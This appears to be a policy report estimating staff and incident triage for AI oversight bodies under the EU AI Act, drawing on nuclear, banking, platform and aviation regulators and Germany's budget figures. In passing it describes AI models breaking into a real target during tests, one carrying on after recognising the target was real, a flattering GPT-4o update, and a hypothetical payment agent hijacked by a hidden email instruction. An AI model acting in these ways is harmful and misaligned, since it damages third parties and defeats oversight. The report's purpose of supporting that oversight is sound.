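Six incidents became public in about two months, counting Anthropic's three separately. An authority that had planned for six such cases a year, arriving independently, would expect one every two months on average. The chance of six or more in a given two-month period would be about one in 1,700.

The reports arrived together because each disclosure gave people a reason to look for other incidents. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and at least three of the six incidents dated from the spring. The number of reports therefore rose much more sharply than the number of incidents.

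A cluster of reports also creates other work. MLex reports that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. If a specialist needed two days to assess each answer, 30 answers would take 60 working days, while the same people were also needed for the incidents.

### What investigators need to know

Most incident databases record what an AI system did and whom it harmed, which is seldom enough to explain why the incident happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. The causes they distinguish are how developers built the system, the context it worked in, and the agent's own errors in observation, reasoning or action.

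In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping agent pays a fraudster's invoice. The same loss could have several causes, and each leaves traces in different records.

| Kind of cause | Possible cause in this case | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer built no filter for instructions hidden in emails | Technical documentation and the agent's standing instructions |
| Context | The fraudster's email contained a hidden instruction, and the agent could pay without approval | Log of what the agent read; list of its tools and permissions |
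| Cognitive error | The agent took the fraudster's instruction for its owner's | The agent's written reasoning and log of its actions |

The developer could add a filter or retrain the model, or the business could require approval for payments. Without the logs, an investigator can't tell which of these would prevent the next loss. Public databases rarely contain such logs, because companies consider them sensitive and nobody has to hand them over.

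Anthropic's three incidents show how much logs can change an assessment. From the outside, all three were unauthorised intrusions. The models' written reasoning showed that an older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, another convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few to show that newer models are safer, but investigators can't examine that question at all unless they know which model and version was involved in each incident.

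At first, even the company may not know what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only suggest that several changes had done harm in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Companies will guess or delay if a first report must name a definite cause.

The Commission's reporting form allows for this. Sidhu and colleagues note that it asks for a likely cause at first and leaves the definite one to the final report. The forms proposed by the OECD and by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ask for much more detail about causes from the start. But the Commission's form has gaps. Its "end date" could mean either the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The form also asks mainly about harm to users,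 although OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face in that test when it was not their user.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that would fill most of these gaps. Companies would mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, and count users and non-users separately. All reports on one incident would share a reference number, so staff wouldn't mistake an update for a new case.

For triage on the first day, staff need only the model and version, what happened, whom it affected, whether the harm is continuing and whom to phone. Arnold and Llerena list questions that can follow once the danger is under control, such as how hard it was for the models to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The authority should also send the company a short standard letter on the first day telling it to keep its logs, because companies may routinely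 delete old ones.

### Ranking incidents by severity

Schemes for judging how serious an AI incident is differ mainly in whether they count harm that has not happened yet. They also differ in purpose, as the AI Act and the code of practice set deadlines for companies, while the World Internet Conference's grid is meant to guide the response.

| Scheme | What it considers | Harm that has not happened yet | Result |
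|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Type of harm | Does not count | Deadline of 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Type of incident or harm | A cybersecurity breach counts by itself | Deadline of 5 days for such a breach, 15 for several other serious harms |
| CSET | Type of harm, how often it occurs and whether anyone can put it right | Counts | Detailed description of the harm |
| World Internet Conference | Urgency and potential consequences | Counts | One of four responses |

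Most of these schemes leave a lot to judgement. Draft EU guidance helps a little with environmental harm. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the guidance, companies should consider the condition of the environment before the damage, and the damage's duration, extent and reversibility.

The World Internet Conference's grid is the easiest to try out. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it can spread and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Two cases to try it on are the Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI described it on 21 July, and a hypothetical hiring tool that unlawfully rejects 20,000 older applicants a year.

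Article 73 would not put the breach first. The hiring tool violates fundamental rights, so it has a 15-day deadline. The breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so its deadline would be no shorter, if the article applied to it at all.

The breach ranks higher on the grid. It was urgent, because other developers were running similar tests and Anthropic halted its own two days later. Its potential consequences were also wide, since a model with the same abilities could break into a hospital's systems. The grid's recommendation for such cases is to test for dangerous abilities before release and prepare to intervene afterwards, which seems right.

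The grid works less well for the hiring tool. The tool's harm builds up gradually and affects many people, so under the grid it calls for long-term monitoring. But monitoring would let the rejections continue, while an authority that proves the breach can order the maker to correct the tool within 15 working days. The grid's designers had broad kinds of risk in mind and set no numerical thresholds, so another case handler might reasonably call 385 unlawful rejections a week urgent.

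An authority could replace the two labels with two questions. How many more people will probably suffer harm this week if nobody acts? What is the worst that the same fault could plausibly do? The hiring tool would probably harm about 385 more people this week, and the worst plausible harm is the loss of a job opportunity. The breach might harm nobody this week, because OpenAI had restricted access to the prototype, but the same fault could plausibly lead to an attack on a critical service. The breach should go to a technical specialist the same day because an attack like that would be so serious. The hiring tool should go to a case handler near the top of that week's list because of the number of people it would probably harm.

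## Staff per firm at regulators of a few large companies

A specialist who has one day to judge a developer's account of a grave incident must already know that developer's models. Staffing at regulators of nuclear plants, large banks, online platforms and aircraft makers is a better guide than complaint caseloads to how many such specialists an authority should employ, because each of these regulators watches a few powerful companies for years.

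### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* describes how they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, and watch tests and repairs. NRC rules give them the same access as the plant's regular employees. Specialists from regional offices visit to check subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. The companies that run the plants pay most of the cost through fees.

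Routine inspection of a typical site with two reactors took 2,012 hours a year, not counting preparation and report writing, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). That is about one and a quarter years of work for one person.

The same document contains some evidence that daily presence helps inspectors find significant problems. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings while checking how well plants identify and correct their own problems. Only 12 of these ranked above the lowest level of safety significance, and none of the 12 came from the large team inspection that each plant received every two years. The NRC's staff concluded that inspectors are more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and when they follow up individual faults. Twelve is a small number, though, and a plant may fix some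 problems because it knows a team is coming.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be one or two specialists with standing access to its test results and incident logs, so they would not have to wait for a report or guess which documents to request. In some weeks they would have little to do. The NRC has this problem too, because its latest changes reduce the residents' routine work by 232 hours a year at each site. It is still keeping two residents, and plans to use some of their spare time for extra inspections after incidents.

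### Joint teams for large banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervised 113 banking groups at the start of 2025. For each one it forms a joint supervisory team of its own staff and staff from the countries where the bank operates. The team plans the year's examinations, follows up on the results and works with separate teams that inspect the bank on site. The ECB sets the size of each team according to the bank's size, business and risks.

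In 2025 the ECB spent €346.3 million on direct supervision, or about €3.1 million per banking group. If one employee costs €200,000 a year including office space and computers, €3.1 million would pay for about 15 people. National authorities pay their own members of the teams, so the actual number of staff per group is higher. The ECB also spent €327.3 million on specialist services and work that covers many banks at once. An AI authority that budgeted only for a team per developer could leave out almost half the cost.

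Banks pay for all of this through an annual fee. For the largest banks, the fee is about 0.19 percent of their administrative expenses and depreciation. Fines do not reduce the fee.

Some of what bank supervisors do has no counterpart in AI oversight. Nearly half of the ECB's 2,549 decisions about individual institutions in 2025 concerned whether particular people were fit to run a bank. An AI authority that copied the number of staff per bank would hire people for work that the AI Act does not require.

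### Document requests backed by fines

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises very large online platforms mostly from a distance. It requests documents, publishes preliminary findings, and can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its turnover. It can also inspect premises and charge platforms an annual fee.

The platforms' main duties began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened a case against X, followed by others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously, though he does not measure this. He also notes that the team was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in enforcing competition law.

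The AI Office has similar powers over general-purpose models. Using them requires no permanent staff at the company, but officials may learn only what they think to ask about. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in developers that signed its code of practice, and that the others can expect more requests for information. Meta had not signed by May 2026, so it could take up more staff time than a similar company that had.

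### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The FAA has to approve every new American aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees in 2019, including 24 engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf. If they spent only a third of their time on this work, the FAA would have needed 500 more people to replace them, 11 times the office's staff.

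The FAA is meant to delegate the review of low-risk, familiar designs to manufacturers and to examine new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. Boeing's tasks included safety documents for MCAS, new flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

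*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA had seriously misunderstood the MCAS software. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, explains that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. Boeing later extended the software to work at lower speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew about the extension, but key colleagues did not understand when the software would activate. FAA engineers fully understood it only after the first crash.

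Boeing's delegates were also in a difficult position, because Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under an older system, delegates had regularly dealt with a contact at the FAA. The newer system put Boeing managers between the delegates and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's experts. This saved the experts' time but made it harder for delegates to warn them.

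More FAA engineers would have solved only part of the problem, because extra experts are of little use if managers ignore them. The office had two technical employees for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. In a later survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their experts in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

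AI authorities will similarly depend on developers' own tests. To avoid the mistake with MCAS, they can ask for a list of every change to a model and have their own specialists examine some of the changes the developer calls minor. They can also give the developer's evaluators a direct phone line to a named specialist. Neither measure takes many staff, but evaluators will use the line only if they feel safe from retaliation. An expert panel whose report the FAA published interviewed Boeing employees who doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them.

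The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks to test whether the FAA could trust Boeing with this delegated task again. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable over eight months, whichever of them issued the certificates, and returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. An AI authority could similarly run a developer's safety tests itself on every other model version and compare the results. However, the FAA's comparison covered only the last stage of production, and Boeing knew it was taking place.

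### More than 300 audits at Boeing

An authority can also inspect a company frequently and still miss serious problems. FAA rules required 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over the three years to September 2023, and inspectors carried out more than 300. In January 2024, a Boeing 737 that the airline had received about two months earlier lost a panel covering an unused exit shortly after take-off.

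Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) attributes the FAA's failure to resolve Boeing's production problems partly to how inspectors chose what to audit. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if each of 300 audits had covered a different process, inspectors would have seen under 5 percent of the total. They often picked the areas they knew best and rarely visited outside the main weekday shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most faulty work, but the FAA did not ask for it. The FAA also kept no record of which processes inspectors had audited unless they found a violation, so it could not tell which ones they had never audited.

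An AI authority could easily repeat these mistakes. Its staff might test every new chatbot for offensive answers, because they have a good test for that, and never examine whether the model can break into computer systems. The authority should keep a list of the tests it has run on each model, including those that found nothing. It should also ask developers for their own records of failures before it decides what to test.

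### How closely staffing follows need

Before the panel blew out, the FAA had 24 safety inspectors assigned to Boeing. A year later it had about 53, with 12 more helping to oversee engines, according to The Air Current. Boeing's factories had not become twice as complicated in that year, so either the earlier number was too low or the later one was partly a response to public alarm. The figures alone are not enough to tell which.

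Elsewhere in the FAA, staffing doesn't seem to match either risk or workload. An audit reported by Shepardson found that the agency had assigned four inspectors to United Airlines' roughly 521 Boeing 737s and three to its 53 Boeing 767s, or about 130 aircraft per inspector for the 737s and 18 for the 767s. The auditors concluded that the agency had too few staff to carry out all the required checks on the 737s.

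The NRC, by contrast, is reducing the staff time it spends on inspections. Between 2000 and 2025, routine inspection hours per site fell by only 7 percent, while the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent. Congress passed a law in 2024 calling for more efficient inspections, and a presidential order in 2025 told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's staff proposed cutting routine inspection hours by 38 percent, to about 1,250 at a typical site. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the proposal.

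In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. This record may mean that plants need fewer inspections, which would make the cut sensible, or that the inspections are keeping them safe. The NRC's staff acknowledged that they could not calculate the necessary hours from these trends.

### How many developers the AI Office supervises

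The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies. That number is a rough minimum for the number of general-purpose model providers, since the Commission may not have written to all of them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers must notify the Commission of such models, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of them. A planner should count the models on that list as well as the companies, because one developer may have several.

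Suppose that ten developers have models with systemic risk. The table applies the staffing levels of the other regulators to them.

| Basis | Staff per company or site | Staff for ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant | 2 | 20 |
| ECB spending on direct supervision, at €200,000 per employee | 15 | 150 |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing's designs in 2019 | 45 | 450 |

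These staffing levels vary too widely to set a budget for an AI oversight body. Two resident inspectors can watch a nuclear plant partly because its design changes slowly and regional specialists help them. The FAA's office covered several aircraft programmes at the largest American manufacturer. An AI developer can change its product in an afternoon, but it may have only one or two models that need close attention.

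The comparisons are still useful for checking a staffing plan. An AI authority that proposed one specialist for ten developers would give each developer a twentieth of the staff time that a nuclear plant gets from its resident inspectors alone, and it should have to explain why that is enough.

### The work in one model evaluation

Staffing depends more directly on how many models the authority tests and how thoroughly it tests them. The table breaks down one evaluation of a new frontier model. The figures are assumptions, and an authority should replace them with its own time records after its first few evaluations.

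| Step | People | Working days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange access and read the developer's own results | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Choose tests and adapt them to the model | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Run the tests and examine the results | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Try to get round the model's safeguards | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Write up the findings and consider the developer's reply | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **140** |

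At 220 working days a year, this comes to about two-thirds of one person's time. But one person could not do it alone, because the tests may require knowledge of computer security, biology and machine learning. If staff do the steps one after another, the evaluation takes nine weeks, and the developer may have released a new version by then.

The NRC has had similar difficulties with large technical inspections. Its full engineering inspection took six people and 490 hours at the plant, and both the NRC and the plants found it hard to schedule. The NRC's staff proposed replacing this inspection and three narrower ones in the same four-year cycle with a yearly two-week visit by two or three people. An AI authority could likewise evaluate each major version briefly and reserve full evaluations for models with new abilities.

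Computing costs depend on how often staff repeat each test, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack in 2 percent of attempts. Staff who ran the test once would almost certainly miss this ability. With n attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64 percent for 50 attempts and 95 percent for 150.

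If the authority runs 200 such tests 150 times each, it needs 30,000 runs. At €2 per run, the computing costs €60,000. If each run is a long task that costs €50, the total is €1.5 million, probably far more than the staff cost. Staff also could not read all the results, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per run. Software would have to pick out the apparent successes, and staff would check those and a random sample of the rest.

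### Outside experts and shared testing

An authority can bring in outside experts instead of employing every kind of specialist. In 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. Their subjects include systemic risks and methods for evaluating models (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

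The sixty experts have other jobs. If each gave the panel 20 days a year, they would provide 1,200 days, equal to between five and six full-time employees. They are most useful on rare subjects. An authority may need a virologist for ten days a year, which is too little work to justify a permanent job. For urgent incidents, it would need an agreement that named experts will answer the telephone within hours.

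Contractors can add working hours, but the authority still needs employees who can judge their work. The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its main supervisory tasks in 2025, about 5 percent of its supervisory spending. It has been creating permanent posts to replace consultants in on-site inspections and in checks of banks' internal risk models. These checks are probably the closest banking equivalent to evaluating an AI model.

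Both experts and employees may hope to work for a developer later. When ECB employees resigned in 2025, the bank temporarily barred one from taking another job and applied safeguards, such as a change of duties, in six other cases. An AI authority would need similar rules, which also take some staff time. If it removes an evaluator from a case because a developer has offered them a job, it needs someone else who can take over.

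Governments can also share testing. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States belong to an international network that, according to Christoph, is working on common evaluation methods. If five authorities each spent 140 days testing the same model, they would use 700 days in total. If they shared 110 days of common tests and each spent 30 days on tests specific to its own language and laws, they would use 260. The AI Office would still have to understand the shared tests well enough to defend them, because a developer facing a fine has the right to see the evidence and challenge it.

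## Governments' and experts' estimates of the staff needed

Governments had to fund AI oversight before they had caseload records, so they set staff numbers from estimates. These came largely from the authorities that wanted the staff and the ministries that had to pay for them. Germany published enough of its calculations for outsiders to check the arithmetic.

### Germany: from 129 posts to 43

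Germany's main AI authority is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. It supervises AI systems wherever the law does not name another authority. An early draft law by the economics and justice ministries, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz und Bundesministerium der Justiz), gave the first estimate of the agency's staffing needs. The government sent parliament a much lower figure in March 2026 with its bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026). *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report by parliament's budget committee, updated that figure in June.

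| Federal Network Agency | Early draft | Bill, March 2026 | Committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Support posts | 29.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| All posts | 129 | 43 | 45 |
| Yearly cost of posts | €17.0 million | €6.2 million | €6.6 million |
| Other yearly costs | €1.4 million | €6.3 million | €6.5 million |
| Total yearly cost | €18.4 million | €12.5 million | €13.1 million |

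Support posts cover work such as personnel, purchasing and IT management. The number of posts fell by two-thirds between the draft and the bill, but the yearly cost fell by only one-third, because the government added almost €5 million a year for things other than its own staff. Of the €6.3 million, €2.2 million is for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under the agency's guidance. The rest pays for training, professional contacts and running IT systems. The bill also says that the agency will need outside experts, because its own staff often have broad knowledge but lack expertise in particular areas of AI.

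The cuts fell most heavily on the upper-middle grade of the civil service, whose staff would handle ordinary cases. Posts in that grade dropped from 36 to 7.7, or by 79 percent. Posts in the top grade, which normally requires a master's degree, dropped from 54 to 23, or by 57 percent. The agency still has staff who can analyse a difficult system.

The ministries had planned 27.9 specialist posts for 2025, another 51.8 for 2026 and the last 20 for 2027, because the AI Act's duties begin on different dates. The bill also changed this timing. It has the same number of posts every year from 2026, although the main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest. A constant number is simpler to budget for, but it is unlikely to match the workload in both 2026 and 2029.

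### Why the estimate fell

Neither document explains the loss of 86 posts. The early draft gives no case numbers or hours, so nobody can compare its assumptions with those in the bill. It is still possible to narrow down how much of the loss came from moving tasks to other authorities.

The ministries' draft had already transferred two large areas of work to other authorities, so those transfers cannot explain the change. Authorities that check products such as machinery and lifts were to check the AI in them too, and financial supervisors were to oversee most AI used in financial services. The bill then moved some more work. State authorities were to supervise AI used by state and local government, since a federal agency may not supervise the states. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health became the channel for warning the Commission and other member states about unsafe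 systems. The Federal Office for Information Security took on part of the work of authorising the bodies that test AI systems.

Excluding the financial supervisor, the bill provides about 33 posts at five other federal bodies. Even if the ministries had originally counted all of these at the Federal Network Agency, 53 of the 86 lost posts would remain unexplained. Some of the 53 may have moved to the states along with the supervision of state and local government, but the bill has no separate figure for that task.

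The estimate may also have fallen because the government counted fewer kinds of work. It includes work that results from German decisions, such as naming an authority, but excludes work that the government attributes directly to EU law, including much of the cost of sandboxes. Nobody outside the ministries can tell whether the earlier figure included such work. Lower assumptions about the workload, or a tighter budget, probably explain a substantial part of the fall, but the percentage cannot be calculated from the documents.

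### Hours without cases

The bill gives the number of minutes each task will take in a year, with 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) equal to one post. The agency's minutes add up to 43 posts, so they include support staff.

| Task of the Federal Network Agency | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
| Complaints | 5.8 |
| Approving and monitoring tests of high-risk systems in real conditions | 5.8 |
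| Coordinating other authorities and advising them | 4.0 |
| Supervision in the sandbox | 3.3 |
| Information and training for companies | 1.9 |
| Contact point for the EU and the public | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Authorising testing bodies | 1.0 |

For nearly every task at a federal body, the bill gives the number of cases as one. For example, it counts the whole year's complaints as a single case that takes 552,960 minutes. Bundesregierung explains that the authorities had no comparable work to draw on, and that cases would differ so much that a figure per case would look more precise than it was. That is a fair reason not to invent an average, but it leaves the estimate unconnected to demand, so the bill doesn't show how many more people the agency would need if complaints doubled.

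The time allotted to complaints comes to 9,216 hours a year. The agency's existing complaints portal for the Digital Services Act received 884 submissions in 2024, according to Bundesregierung's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026), a government reply to questions in parliament. If the agency received that many AI complaints, staff would have more than ten hours for each. They would have 57 minutes for each if it received 9,746, the number that Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector received in 2025.

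Ten hours would be generous, because the complaints office mainly checks who is responsible and forwards the complaint. Fifty-seven minutes might still be enough for that, but would leave little time to look for patterns. The only early evidence of demand comes from the agency's AI help desk, which received about 90 enquiries between July 2025 and January 2026. None of the 55 enquiries from companies and public bodies was a complaint, so they are a poor guide to what the public will send.

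The 17.8 posts for market surveillance have to cover software used in hiring, education, policing and border control, among other areas. If an inspection took one person half a year, as in the earlier example, these staff could do at most 35 inspections a year if they did nothing else. The 1.7 posts for fines amount to 2,656 hours. A single contested case against a large company could use up much of that time, which would make it hard for the agency to fine companies for a first serious breach.

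### The other 284 posts

The Federal Network Agency accounts for only a small part of the staff Germany expects to need. The bill gives the number of posts for some of the other bodies, but only minutes of work for the rest. The figures below convert those minutes to posts at 1,600 hours per post. This method matches the number of posts the bill gives for four federal bodies, so it should be reliable for the others, though the states may calculate a working year slightly differently.

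| Body | Posts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| State authorities | 231 (converted) | Checking AI in products; cooperation with other authorities |
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | See above |
| Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) | 20 (converted) | AI in banking, insurance and other financial services |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | Cybersecurity assessments |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | Advice on AI used by security agencies |
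| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | Notifying the Commission and other countries |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | Joint guidance and difficult cases |
| Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency | 2.5 (converted) | Sharing information on discrimination |
| **Total** | **327** | |

Germany's full estimate is therefore more than seven times the figure of 43 posts. The yearly cost to all these authorities is about €49.0 million, of which the federal government pays €15.9 million and the states €33.1 million. The states' share is extrapolated from a survey of states that do 76.5 percent of all state market surveillance. Its accuracy depends on how well officials who check machinery or toys can predict the extra work that AI will cause.

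Cooperation between authorities accounts for about 71 of the estimated posts, or more than one in five. The states expect to need the equivalent of 55 posts for exchanging findings, writing opinions and otherwise working with other authorities, which is more than the Federal Network Agency's whole AI staff. Federal bodies account for the rest. The National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks the cost estimates in German bills, warned of fragmented supervision and duplicated structures. It did not object to the estimate, but called it especially uncertain and asked the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon.

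The way an authority is funded may affect its estimate of the staff it needs. BaFin expects to need 19.6 posts for market surveillance in finance alone, compared with the Federal Network Agency's 17.8 for a much wider range of uses. BaFin charges its costs to the companies it supervises, so it has less reason to keep its estimate low than the Federal Network Agency, which has to compete for money in the federal budget. But finance may also need more work, because BaFin oversees a great many firms and already inspects them.

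### What the law kept

In June, Parliament added two posts to the agency's total to cover extra coordination with the states, a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and an easier-to-use complaints procedure. Parliament also adapted the bill to the later dates for high-risk systems, but did not reduce or postpone any posts.

The final law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains no staff numbers, and the posts depend on the yearly budgets. A committee of the Bundestag (2026) had recommended rejecting a motion to fill the agency's posts promptly once the law took effect. The vote still allowed quick hiring but left the agency without the motion's commitment to it.

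The government must review the new system twice. Its bill provided for one review within three years, and the law adds an earlier one, due within 18 months of the law taking effect, by late January 2028. By then the rules for high-risk hiring and credit systems will have applied for less than two months, so the first review can cover complaints but hardly any compulsory incident reports. The second review is due by late July 2029 and must consider whether the authorities think they have enough money, equipment and staff. Their opinions will be much more useful if they also provide records of the hours spent on each kind of case.

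The Federal Network Agency is the country's central complaints office, and other AI authorities must send it a copy of any complaint they receive and handle themselves. It can therefore count all complaints in one place and notice when several authorities receive complaints about the same product. This should keep warnings from being scattered as they were before the Washington collision.

The government reported in its February 2026 reply that the agency had 34.18 full-time equivalents working on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together on 1 January. This is almost the same as the 33.2 specialist posts in the bill, but it covers existing staff, who worked mostly on online platforms. Parliament had not yet given the agency any duties under the AI Act, and the government could not say which staff would take them on.

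### Other estimates for national authorities

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time equivalents, depending on the authorities it already had. Germany now expects to need 327 posts, about thirteen times the top of that range and almost half the total of 675 if all 27 member states had needed 25 each.

The two estimates cover somewhat different work. The Commission's estimate was for the 2021 proposal, which was a shorter law, and the German figure includes advice to companies, the sandbox and a great deal of coordination. The Commission also had a reason to present its proposal as affordable. Even the Federal Network Agency's reduced figure is well above the maximum of the Commission's range, so the range is still useful as a warning that early estimates can be too low.

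Poland has instead planned a single new authority, whose budget has been in dispute. A single authority needs less coordination than Germany's network, and its one budget is easier to see but also easier for a finance ministry to cut. Germany's total is spread over federal bodies and 16 states, which makes it harder to target for cuts but also harder for parliament to judge.

### How many people the AI Office has

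Reported figures for the AI Office differ because they describe different groups. The whole Office had over 140 staff in June 2026, including people who fund research and promote the use of AI in industry as well as those who enforce the law. About 40 worked in the safety unit, which deals with the risks of the most advanced models. The 38 people added over the summer are not necessarily all evaluators, because the Office also gained the job of supervising AI systems built into large online platforms.

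Critics want much larger teams. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for 200. Even if all 38 of the summer's recruits had joined the safety unit, it would have had about 78 people, about half of Pour Demain's figure. Voss's figure is five times the size of the safety unit in June but only about 40 percent more than the whole Office, so a target has to specify which staff it counts.

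If there are ten developers of the most capable models, 160 people would be 16 per developer. That is close to the number of staff that the European Central Bank's spending on direct supervision would pay for, which is about 15 per large bank. The safety unit's 40 people would be four per developer, twice the number of resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant. The comparison with bank supervision makes 160 look plausible but does not show that the Office needs that many. Both calls come from people who want stricter oversight, and the Commission has a limited budget, so the figures from either side may be biased.

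### Posts that are hard to fill

An authority can have enough posts but be unable to fill them. The German bill values an hour of work in the top civil service grade at €67.60, or €108,160 for a year of 1,600 hours. Leading AI developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Authorities will find it harder to recruit the few people who know how to test a frontier model than to recruit lawyers and case handlers.

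The AI Office also has fewer candidates to choose from, because EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state. Many people experienced in testing advanced models work in Britain or the United States, and those without EU citizenship are usually ineligible. The Office can still bring in some of them through contracts with outside organisations.

The German government also expects a shortage of specialists. It argued against giving part of the Federal Network Agency's work to the data protection authorities because separate authorities would compete for the same people. Yet the bill spreads AI work over seven federal bodies and the states. The agency's coordination centre is meant to share expertise among them, with four posts and some money for outside experts. Four people could not give much help if several state authorities faced difficult cases in the same month.

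Slow legislation delays hiring further. Under the early draft, the agency would have had its first 27.9 specialist posts in 2025, but the law took effect only on 29 July 2026. Candidates with other offers are unlikely to wait a year for a parliament to create a post.

### A forecast built from the number of reports

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed rules requiring organisations to report cyberattacks. It first estimated that the rules would cover 316,244 organisations, which would send 210,525 reports by 2033. It put the federal government's cost at $1.2 billion, including the systems needed to receive the reports.

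That is about $5,700 per report, roughly 250 times what NASA pays its contractor for each aviation report. The gap is partly because NASA's figure covers an established system and leaves out other government costs. The average would also be a poor guide for an AI authority that receives few reports, because many costs, such as the cost of building a secure database, hardly depend on the number of reports.

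The American forecast could easily be wrong, since nobody had counted reports under these rules before. But if organisations send twice as many reports as expected, the agency can see which assumption failed and recalculate the part of its budget that depends on volume. The Federal Network Agency cannot correct its figure of 552,960 minutes this way until it has counted its complaints and recorded how long they take.

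## A worked calculation of staff and priorities

An authority can estimate how many staff it needs from the number of cases and the hours each one takes, then replace its guesses with actual figures as it collects them. This example uses an imaginary authority that takes complaints from the public, supervises ten large AI developers and inspects ordinary companies.

### The formula

*Leitsätze für die Personalbedarfsermittlung* (Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder, 2024), the staffing principles of Germany's federal and state audit courts, gives the basic method. The planner multiplies the yearly number of cases by the average handling time, then divides by the hours one person works in a year. If a step occurs in only some cases, the planner counts how often it occurs.

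Complaints go through up to three steps. Someone reads and sorts every complaint (screening), a case handler checks the facts of some of them (review), and a team investigates a few. The formula is

staff = N × (s + r × v + i × w) ÷ (H × b)

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, complaints a year | 10,000 | Assumption |
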